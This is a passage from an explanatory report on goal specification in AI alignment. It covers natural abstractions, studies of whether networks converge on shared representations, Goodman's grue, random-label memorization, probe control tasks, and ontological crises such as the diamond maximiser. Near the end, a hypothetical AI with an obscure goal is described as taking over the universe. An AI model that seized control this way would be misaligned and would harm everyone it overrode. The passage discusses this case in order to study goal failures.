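The division into batches matters because a single flip provides very little information about the bias, while a batch of 1,000 is enough to estimate it to within about 0.03. The bias is therefore far from redundant across single flips. Grouping the flips also keeps the error bounds smaller, since they grow with the number of observables.

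### What the theorem means for a goal

Suppose a goal assigns a score to a room's temperature, and an agent's model represents the air by some z that meets the theorem's assumptions. The temperature is then a function of z, T = h(z), so the planner can score a predicted state by first calculating h(z). The agent does not need new sensors or a new model of the air. Its designers only have to find h, for example by fitting a probe to thermometer readings.

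A goal about a redundant variable is as safe as one about a natural latent, because any redundant variable is a function of every mediator. For example, the goal could be about whether the room is warmer than 20 °C. If a variable is not redundant, some permissible model will not determine it.

| Variable | Mediator? | Redundant? | Guaranteed to be a function of any other mediator? |
|---|---|---|---|
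| Temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the room is warmer than 20 °C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complete microstate of one corner | Yes | No | No |
| Position of particle 57 | No | No | No |

Bob's model may contain a variable that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the position of particle 57, but Alice can't be sure that it does. His model may also not single out a guaranteed variable. For example, whether the number of mugs on a shelf is odd passes the redundancy test, because either of two photographs taken a minute apart would show it, but few learners would ever have a use for it.

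The household robot shows how much the assumptions exclude. It makes no predictions about molecules, so the theorem does not establish whether its 512 numbers determine the air temperature. They might do so roughly, if frost on the windows and thick jumpers helped it predict the camera's images. Two radon detectors at opposite ends of the cellar would agree, which makes the radon level close to redundant across their readings, but the theorem does not apply there either because the robot does not predict those readings.

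Even when the theorem applies, finding h may take a lot of computation. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that results of this kind count bits of information and ignore how a model encodes them. Their example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A model that stored only the scrambled version of a variable would contain all the information about it, but no planner could use it. Wentworth agreed entirely with this objection, and the 2025 theorem does not resolve it because it also measures everything in bits. The theorem therefore removes the need for new data about the world but does not limit the computation needed to find h. Trained networks that share such variables usually seem to store them in a usable form, but this has to be tested by experiment.

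### Whether separate networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell's first evidence that different learners converge on the same concepts comes from people. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the baby had to consider every conceivable category, so nearly all the work of narrowing down what the word might refer to must happen before the baby hears it. They also cite networks that contain concepts people can recognize, and the practice of merging separately trained networks into one that works.

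According to Quanta Magazine (2026), most early comparisons of neural networks' internal representations covered only computer vision, and a 2021 paper described an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after the first line of Tolstoy's novel, in which all successful models are alike. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola extended the idea across kinds of data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text.

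In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the 2024 test with stricter statistics. They gave 1,024 pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language networks, and recorded how every layer of each network represented its input. They used three families of language models (all from 2022 and 2023) and five families of vision models in several sizes, which made 204 pairs of networks.

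They compared the networks in two ways. A neighbourhood measure takes a picture, finds the ten pictures the vision network places closest to it, and counts how many of their captions are among the ten captions the language network places closest to the original picture's caption. Two unrelated networks would agree on about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. A global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the pictures with the similarities between all the captions.

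Gröger and colleagues found that network size distorts the scores. When a network describes each item with more numbers than there are items in the test, even unrelated representations appear to agree on the global measures. In some of the 204 pairs, the networks used up to eight times as many numbers as there were items. Depth also distorts the scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks of 30 layers have 900 pairs of layers, and the highest of 900 scores will look good even if none of them reflects real similarity.

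To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer matched their texts, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took the score τ that only 5 per cent of shuffled runs exceeded and rescaled the real score s as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), counting anything below τ as zero.

The correction removed much of the apparent global convergence. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure, the Procrustes distance, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbourhood measure, it stayed at about 0.85. A test with video encoders gave the same pattern, though only the larger encoders showed the neighbourhood trend. The networks agree on which items are close to one another but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker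 "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also covers 204 pairs of models and varies how closely two networks must agree. Under a fairly loose requirement, the agreement score that also took similarities into account was about 84 per cent of the score for shared structure alone, both among neighbours and in the overall arrangement. Under stricter requirements, agreement weakened at both scales, and significant agreement became rarer in the overall arrangement than among neighbours.

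If this is right, separately trained networks may share goals that people specify by resemblance, such as "more scenes like these ten photographs". A goal that depends on an exact distance in one network's representation would be unlikely to transfer to another.

Shared training data could account for much of the agreement, so controlled experiments are useful. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports that models trained on several tasks develop aligned representations even when no two models share a task. But when models trained on all the tasks were fine-tuned to add new cities, some tasks actively prevented the new cities from fitting in with the old ones. Agreement about existing concepts therefore does not ensure that a new one will be easy to add.

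Other evidence is less favourable. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite experiments in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical operation.

### Whether the concepts depend on the observer

The concept of temperature may seem inevitable only to creatures of our size. An agent that cared about the position of one particular molecule would group the microstates of the gas by where that molecule is, and knowing the pressure or temperature would not help it locate the molecule. So which summary of the gas is useful seems to depend on the agent's goal.

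Wentworth answered this objection in a discussion with another researcher. He argued that an agent can't freely choose which groupings to track, because its observations limit what it can tell apart. Chaos soon erases whatever imprecise observations revealed about a single molecule. After that, only pressure, volume and temperature still help the agent predict the molecule, even if it cares only about that molecule. Even these don't help predict a quantity as fine as the tenth significant bit of the molecule's position, so the agent needs no summary for it.

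Wentworth accepted a weaker form of the objection. He agreed that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and that an agent can't track something it can't deduce from its observations. But he argued that a sufficiently general agent can extend its senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras. He compared such an agent to a board game player who learns the winning condition late and so should collect resources and general tools early. Similarly, the agent should learn concepts that might serve many different goals. Wentworth therefore expects two general agents to end up with similar concepts even if they started with different senses and goals.

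That conclusion does not follow for every concept. An agent with limited resources will mostly learn what its actual goals require, and an unfamiliar concept may depend on many others it also lacks. The argument also covers only concepts that are useful as means. The category of kosher animals matters to observant Jews. An agent that studied only animals would have little reason to invent it, though one that wanted to predict what people eat would have to learn it. If an agent's final goal refers to a category that doesn't help predict anything, the agent must learn that category in addition to the shared ones.

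### Convergence on a human-scale world

A related objection, made in *An Ontology of Representations*, is that current AI systems are converging on the "statistical signature of the human-scale world", filtered through human instruments and theories. People choose what to photograph and what to write about. The pictures and captions in the tests above also come from people, so two networks could score high because they found the structure of reality or because they found the habits of the people who recorded it.

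The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, offers an account compatible with both. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have similar shapes despite having very different ancestors, because they evolved under similar pressures in similar surroundings. On this view, learners converge on a concept in the same way, and the convergence can be real and useful yet break down when the architecture or training changes.

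If concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense, a designer can expect even a very different AI to represent something like a mug. If concepts converge only under similar pressures, the designer can expect this of a network trained on human pictures and text, but should check again after each large change in training. Experiments so far don't favour either account because they compare networks with broadly similar training. Comparing networks that learned only from sonar or chemical sensors would be a stronger test.

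There is a stronger case for expecting learners to share temperature than most other concepts, because its usefulness follows from physics and not from what people like to photograph. The temperature an observer measures still depends on how large a patch of air they average over, because air in the same room can vary in temperature. In a room with a radiator, for example, the air near the ceiling is warmer than the air at the floor. Many patch sizes give nearly the same answer, though, which makes temperature a good concept to share.

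### How much the theory explains

Chan, Lang and Jenner's more fundamental objection is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, either both to the left or both to the right. Physicists may describe them by their two positions, or by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The side is redundant in the first description, because each position reveals it, but not in the second, where only the centre of mass does.

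Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because nearby things interact and distant things mostly don't, so nobody would naturally mix the states of five distant places into one variable. One reviewer remained unconvinced, since describing many particles by their centre of mass is reasonable and mixes distant places. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob divide the observables in the same way. Two agents that divide the world differently might therefore predict everything equally well and still not share the concept a goal refers to.

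Earlier versions of the theory also depended on infinities. One of Wentworth's results described the information that survives at an unlimited distance from its source, and Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the speed of a gear matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Soares objected similarly to a theorem that needed infinitely many variables, because he wanted to understand concepts such as "window" and there are only finitely many windows. *Natural Latents* largely answers these objections, because its results hold for two observables and give errors in bits.

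Soares also complained that the mathematics tended to assume that a small summary exists, when the real puzzle is why small summaries exist so often. Wentworth accepted this as a large gap, and it remains one. *Natural Latents* states that an exact natural latent exists exactly when the parts are independent given the value of some constraint that always holds between them. But it does not show how often such constraints occur in the world, and many sets of variables have no natural latent.

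Soares shares the hope behind the research but doubts that it will go as far as Wentworth thinks. He guesses that if the definition of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include windows, very many things will qualify, and which of them a mind notices will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. If so, a designer who gives an agent a goal about windows could not assume that its world model already has a variable for them, although the agent might learn one quickly.

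Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticized the lack of experiments. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major test had been done. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small image networks and was more interested in finding the right theory than in producing a defensible proof. Later work on convergence between networks has produced much more data, but it tests whether networks resemble one another, not whether the concepts they share are natural latents.

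### A wider set of test concepts

Most of the worked examples have been easy. The 2026 forum post *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins and rarely discussing friendship or goodness, although much of the interest in the theory comes from its possible use for human values. It proposes checking a set of examples whenever the theory changes, as programmers rerun tests after changing their code.

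The list begins with an enclosed gas, balls and oranges, continues with dogs, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. It distinguishes categories from individuals, such as dogs in general from a dog called Fido. This matters for goals because an agent may well learn the category "dog" from any large set of pictures, but an agent with the goal of keeping Fido healthy must also be able to tell Fido from every similar dog.

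Readers of the post suggested harder cases. One reader proposed honesty and asked whether a person who sets out poisoned bait for ants is being dishonest. Most people would say no, apparently because they do not see ants as partners in communication. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might see people the same way, and so could have a concept of honesty that did not cover its dealings with us.

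Another reader proposed chairs. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats look very different but belong together because one person can sit on each of them. The household robot would probably learn the category anyway, because it helps to predict where people will sit. A learner that never observed anyone sitting would still represent the same objects' shapes, materials and positions, but would have little reason to group them.

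## Grue and other arbitrary categories

Stools and airplane seats belong together because people sit on them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a category with no such purpose. Let t be a future date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Suppose the householder asks the robot to maximise the number of grue things in the house, and agrees that only the robot's camera counts as examining.

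A green mug that the robot saw this morning is grue. It will still be grue in 2031, because being grue does not require an object to change colour in 2030. A blue mug that the robot saw this morning is not grue, but one sealed in a parcel until 2030 is.

### Planning for grue things

Let eᵢ be 1 if the camera recorded object i before t, and 0 otherwise. The score of a predicted state is the number of objects in it that are green with eᵢ = 1 or blue with eᵢ = 0.

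The planner can use this score directly. Before 2030 the robot should look at every green thing in the house, leave unopened any parcel that might contain something blue, and paint green whatever it has already seen in another colour. From 2030 it should paint new arrivals blue. These plans look odd, but the robot finds them with the same search it would use for green things, and its knowledge of paint and parcels still applies.

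The model already represents colour, and a clock supplies the date. The robot may lack a record of what it has examined, since its 512 numbers cover only recent events. A log with one bit per object would provide that record, and would take 375 bytes for 3,000 household objects.

### Why examples gathered before the date cannot teach it

Goodman was interested in evidence, not goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, every emerald examined before t and found to be green is also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two generalizations imply different colors for the first emerald examined after t. Goodman called the problem of choosing between them the new riddle of induction. Only some generalizations gain support from their instances. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence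 that all copper does, but meeting a third son in a room is no evidence that every man there is a third son.

The robot's makers can state the goal in one line of code, but they can't teach it by example until it is too late to be useful. Suppose that in 2026 they have the robot examine 10,000 objects, each labelled grue or not grue. Every object labelled grue will be green, because the robot has examined all of them before 2030. "Green" therefore fits the labels perfectly, and no further example from before 2030 could distinguish grue from green. A robot that learned "green" would be right about every object until that date and wrong about new ones afterwards.

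### Natural and gerrymandered properties

The course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) list unnaturalness among the possible answers to what is wrong with grue. The best-known account of naturalness comes from the philosopher David Lewis. He allowed that the members of any collection share a property in a thin sense, even if all they have in common is belonging to that collection. Only a few properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties, such as mass and electric charge, appear in the laws of physics. The rest are arbitrary to some degree.

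Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree. A property is fairly natural if a short chain of definitions connects it to the perfectly natural ones. Mass is more natural than green, which is more natural than grue. But grue is still far from the least natural property, because people can define it in a sentence.

Description length, the number of bits needed to specify something, quantifies a ranking like this. Suppose the robot's model has a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts, so specifying one, such as "green", takes about 10 bits. The definition of grue needs "examined", "green" and "blue" (30 bits), a day within the next century (15 bits) and the either-or pattern that joins them (say 10 bits). That comes to about 55 bits, 45 more than green, which is too small a difference to matter in building a robot.

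### The price of a list

Now suppose the householder gives the robot a list of objects and tells it to keep as many of them dry as possible. Someone made the list by flipping a fair coin for each of a million numbered objects in a warehouse, so nothing connects the listed objects except the list itself.

Each object needs one bit, so the list takes a million bits. If the robot knows in advance that exactly half the objects count, it saves only about 10 bits, because there are about 2^999,990 ways to choose half of a million objects. No code shortens a typical list, just as none shortened a typical microstate of the room.

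A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, so the list is easy to store. Supplying it is harder, because a person entering one label every two seconds for eight hours a day would need about 70 days.

A simple rule with exceptions falls between the two. Suppose every green object in the warehouse counts and no other object does, except that the rule gives the wrong answer for 1,000 objects out of the million. The price of the exceptions follows from a count of the possible lists:

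1. Picking one object out of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.93 bits, so naming 1,000 of them in order takes about 19,932 bits.
2. The order does not matter, and 1,000 objects can be put in 1,000! different orders. Ignoring the order saves log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,529 bits.
3. This leaves about 11,400 bits. (The requirement that no object appears twice changes the result by less than one bit.)

Each exception therefore costs about 11.4 bits, and the exceptions together take 1.4 kilobytes.

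| Category | What the agent stores | Approximate bits | What it does with a new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green things | One term from its vocabulary | 10 | Looks at the colour |
| Grue things | A rule about colour and examination | 55 | Checks the date and the colour |
| Green things, with 1,000 exceptions in a million | The rule and the exceptions | 11,400 | Applies the rule and occasionally errs |
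| An arbitrary half of a million objects | One bit for each object | 1,000,000 | Has nothing to go on |

### Objects that are not on the list

Suppose the robot has seen the labels of the first 600,000 objects. If a coin decided each label, every way of labelling the other 400,000 is still equally likely. Exactly half of those ways include object 600,001, so its chance of being a member is still one half. If the list contains exactly half the objects, earlier labels give a little information, but finding a member makes the next object less likely to be one, not more. After the first object turns out to be a member, the second's chance falls from one half to 499,999 in 999,999.

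Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of learning from examples, expresses this through the capacity of a class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of objects that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the theory's main result, that success on examples is a reliable sign of success on new cases if the capacity is finite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. The class of all subsets of the warehouse's million objects has a capacity of a million, so the guarantee becomes useful only when there are about as many examples as objects, and by then the robot has nearly the whole list.

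When a lorry delivers new objects, the robot can reasonably take the goal to cover only the original million and ignore the new ones. It can also ask the householder, if the householder has a way of deciding. Failing that, it can value each new object at half a listed one and protect all the new ones equally. Extending the list by resemblance, so that a new crate counts if the most similar old crate did, would replace the householder's goal with one of the robot's own.

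Some categories look as random as coin flips but still apply to new objects. Suppose an object counts if the SHA-512 hash of its serial number is even. A learner that saw only labelled examples would do no better than chance on new objects, but an agent that has the formula can classify any of them. So a learner may fail to find a rule from examples even when the rule has a short description.

### Networks trained on random labels

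In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn such lists. They trained standard image networks twice each, once on the correct labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels, using the same learning settings. Their smaller dataset, CIFAR10, contains 50,000 training images in ten classes such as birds and trucks, so random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time.

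An Inception network with 1.65 million weights fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78 per cent on new images, which is chance level. When the same network was trained on the correct labels without extra safeguards against overfitting, it also scored 100 per cent in training, but it reached 85.75 per cent on new images. The larger dataset, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network learned 95.20 per cent of its random labels and scored 0.11 per cent on new images, compared with 59.80 per cent on new images after training on the correct labels.

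Learning the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. One network, AlexNet, failed to learn the random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But most of the networks had ample capacity to memorize them. The random CIFAR10 labels contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000, bits, and Inception had about ten weights per bit.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples, each a list of d numbers. For the warehouse, with n = 1,000,000 objects and the robot's d = 512, that is 2,000,512 weights. The proof requires every object to have a different encoding, which the robot's encoder does not guarantee.

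They then randomized only some of the labels, which is close to a rule with exceptions. The networks learned the remaining pattern and memorized the random labels. Their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training networks on random labels sometimes helped when they were later fine-tuned on fresh images, because they had learned properties of the images themselves. Under other conditions it hurt, because their later layers had become specialized. An agent that memorizes an arbitrary list may therefore find its next category easier or harder to learn.

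The 2016 results also weaken a common reason for trusting examples, because if the same network can fit both real and random labels, classical theory cannot explain why it generalizes from the real ones. According to many newer explanations, training favors the simplest rule that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of rules, and that no theorem links a single rule's simplicity to its success on new cases. Makers who teach a goal by example rely on a preference that often works, without a proof that it will pick the category they meant.

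### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also memorize a list, which makes it hard to tell whether a model represents a variable or the probe supplied it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They used ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech, one of 45 possible tags, from those numbers.

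For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag, so "walk" might be tagged as an article wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

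| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But a probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels for the whole vocabulary almost as well as it learned the real tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but a smaller hidden layer did. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, which suggests that the real categories take fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary ones.

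*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for always giving a word the same tag, when "love" in real English can be a noun or a verb. The paper adds that the best possible model for a control task memorizes the tags and guesses the most frequent one for a word it has never seen. This is a fair criticism of a language test, and it also describes arbitrary goals precisely, since an agent with a list of labeled objects can do no better than guess the most frequent label for a new object.

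A second objection is that accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeats the task on a model with random weights, and the accuracy of all three probing methods drops substantially. A trained model seems to make words easier to tell apart, which helps the probe. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech probes, with a random tag for each word in the dataset.

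Where the variable comes from may not matter for planning. If engineers attach a probe to the robot's model and it identifies the listed crates correctly, the planner can use the probe's output as an objective even though the model never represented the list. The source does matter when a new crate arrives, because a probe that has only memorized labels will still give an answer, but it will be a guess.

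### Where an unnatural goal is harder to pursue

Unnatural goals take more memory (10 bits for green, a million for the list) and make generalization harder or impossible, but they need not make planning much harder. A robot that has the rule for grue plans about as easily as one that wants green things, because evaluating the goal adds only one lookup and one comparison per object.

Even the list adds little computation to evaluating a plan, since the robot only has to read one stored bit for each object. But the robot also has to recognize the listed objects and find them. If two white mugs from the same set look identical and only one is listed, the robot has to keep track of which is which, and it may permanently lose track after one trip through the dishwasher. A mark on the base of one would let the robot tell them apart. Finding listed objects is also harder than finding green mugs,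 because someone can learn which shops sell green mugs, but knowing where one listed object is doesn't help the robot find the others.

If Yudkowsky's aliens paid a robot for each listed object, it would need the same 125 kilobytes and the same marks on the mugs as a robot that wanted the objects for their own sake. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis still holds, because the extra difficulty comes from the goal. The thesis allows an agent with any such list as its goal, but in practice the agent will be competent only about the objects that someone has already labelled.

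### The vocabulary the model starts with

The bit counts above assume a model that already has "green" and "blue". Goodman answered the objection that grue's definition mentions a date by introducing a second word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "green" has to be defined as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so green is the category whose definition mentions a date. A model with that vocabulary would need 10 bits for grue and 55 for green.

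Goodman concluded that no feature of the words themselves distinguishes those suited to generalization. He thought that we prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past generalizations. Similarly, a trained model's concepts are the ones that helped it predict in the past. They also depend on the environment in which it learned. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a forum essay, points out that latent variables belong to an environment, so a learner in a changed environment would need new ones.

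The philosopher Richard Swinburne distinguished green from grue by how people test for them. People can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue they must know whether it was examined before t. This approach also seems right for machine learners. The robot's camera responds to the light from a mug but not to the date, so a model that learns from its images will represent green more easily than grue, whatever words its makers use. Greenness also shows in almost every patch of the mug's glaze, much as a natural latent shows in every part of a system. If a robot's camera swapped green and blue on 1 January 2030, its model might represent grue more easily than green.

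The choice of vocabulary has a limited effect on description length. A model that starts with grue and bleen can define green and blue in 55 bits each, so its description of any category is at most about 110 bits longer than an ordinary model's. That difference is enough to make grue's description shorter than green's, but it is negligible compared with the million bits needed for the arbitrary list.

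The exception is a vocabulary that already contains a word for the list. Further training can add such a word to a model, and a goal that uses it then takes about 10 bits to state, but the model now has to store the million bits that the goal would otherwise include.

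## Diamonds and ghosts: goals written in another model's terms

A new word for the warehouse list would at least belong to the model that does the planning. But many goals use words from some other model, because people state goals in the terms they use to understand the world. The planner then has to work out which of its own variables, if any, those words refer to.

The standard example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent with vast computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts for as long as it stays bound this way.

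According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, this goal is appealing because it is crisply defined. It involves no subtle human values, so any remaining difficulty must come from connecting the definition to the agent's model. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since physicists could still find something beneath quarks. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find its representation in the model. The household robot may represent diamond rings somewhere in its 512 numbers, but none of those numbers is labeled "carbon".

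### When an agent replaces its model

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and variables in which its model describes the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for an agent's adoption of a new ontology in which its old goal may not be well defined. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can't plan towards its goal until it decides what the goal means in the new model.

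A reference page on LessWrong gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that depended on that faith. The temperature case is much easier, since physicists know how to define temperature in quantum terms. Bayesian Investor complains in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that writers usually choose examples like temperature, where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

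In a less obvious case, the diamond maximiser learns chemistry from people who have never heard of neutrons and who define carbon only by its chemical behaviour. Later it discovers carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, because the old model could not tell the two kinds apart. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have some of the parts and abilities that make up a human mind, so redefining "person" in terms of those parts implicitly decides how much chimpanzees matter.

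In the aliens' test, an agent paid for diamonds could find out whether the aliens pay for carbon-14. An agent that wants diamonds for their own sake has to decide for itself whether carbon-14 counts. Aliens who had never thought about neutrons would face the same choice, so the difficulty comes from the incomplete goal, not from wanting diamonds for their own sake. It is therefore not the kind of extra difficulty that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis denies.

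Most such crises would not involve new physics. A realistic agent would use models at several levels, reasoning about wings when it designs an aeroplane and atoms when it does chemistry. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of. The household robot could have a small crisis after a software update that retrains its encoder. The 512 numbers would change their meaning, and a probe that used to read the weight of the milk carton might produce nonsense.

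### An agent that never gives up its first model

Not every agent can have an ontological crisis. When Armstrong classified these crises by how badly they disrupt an agent's preferences, a reader objected that some agents never change ontology. Suppose the designers write both the utility function and the prior (the agent's starting probabilities for different possible worlds) in terms of the same objects. Whatever the agent observes, it can only explain the observations with those objects or become more confused. Its utility function still applies unchanged, though the function may no longer match reality as the designers intended.

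An example on Arbital uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. A variant called AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them around 1900. Its model records each atom as a number for its type, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is type 6, so a utility function for diamond only has to count the type 6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type 6 atoms.

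If AIXI-atomic ran in our universe, it would eventually see the results of quantum experiments. It could not conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical, because it has no such hypothesis. The simplest explanation left would be a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and its behaviour in our universe would be hard to predict.

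We can describe AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. The expected score of an action a is the sum of P(w) × U(w, a) over all possible worlds w. A world has no effect on the choice of action if its probability is zero or if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. So an agent that doesn't believe in quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but is indifferent to everything made of them.

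This agent may still be harmful. Armstrong thought an agent that had lost all influence over its utility would probably do nothing, but readers replied that it would act on whatever unlikely possibilities remained. One imagined an AI that only wants to move a speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets some very unlikely condition. It would still take over the universe in case the speck was there.

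The reader's objection is correct about agents of this design, but it doesn't help the designers, who wanted diamonds. AIXI-atomic pursues its goal with full competence, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but the designers failed to give it the goal they meant. Most trained systems are not of this design, since further training can change every variable they use.

### De Blanc's maps between two models

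De Blanc proposed a procedure for an agent that does replace its model. Programmers write a utility function U for an old model, O₀, whose terms they understand. The agent later comes to believe that a new model, O₁, is more accurate. Both models have a finite number of states and the same actions and sensor readings. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading.

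The procedure constructs a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The score of a new state s is then the average of the old scores:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r, s) × U(r)

Here φ(r, s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state r. De Blanc also constructs a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse.

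He wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should match them nearly exactly. To make this precise, write Tˣ for the table of probabilities that action x leads from one state to another, and A for the table of sensor readings in each state, with subscripts 0 and 1 for the two models. The procedure looks for the maps that do best at four tasks:

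1. Predict the new model's next state by translating into the old model, acting there and translating back. For every action, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.
2. Do the same in the other direction, so that φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ is close to T₀ˣ.
3. Predict the new model's sensor readings from the old one, so that A₀φ is close to A₁.
4. Predict the old model's sensor readings from the new one, so that A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀.

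De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the predicted one. It is zero for a perfect prediction. For an outcome that is certain, the divergence is about 0.15 bits if the translation gives it a probability of 0.9, and infinite if the translation gives it a probability of 0.

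### A corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The program started with random maps, made small changes and kept those that reduced the total penalty, a method known as hill-climbing. Different starting points led to different solutions, and this is the map φ from the best of ten runs:

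| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match exactly, because a map that sent the new right end to a middle place would predict the wrong sensor reading and incur an infinite penalty. The new middle place is about equally likely to be either of the old middle places. The old goal gave one point to old place 4, so the translated goal gives one point to new place 5 and none to the others. The agent should walk to the right end, as most people would expect.

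Other goals translate less cleanly. If the goal had been to stand in old place 2, the new scores would be the second row of the table, with the full score for new place 2 and about half for new place 3. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the end places, and it holds fairly well for the old middle places, which map back to themselves about 85 per cent of the time. But the new middle place maps back to itself only 28 per cent of the time, because a model with four places can't represent five separately.

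The result also depends on what the sensors show. De Blanc concedes that the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be the right place to stand if the programmers had written "right end" only because a coat hook hung at the fourth place, but neither model includes the programmers' reason for choosing the goal.

### Where the procedure breaks down

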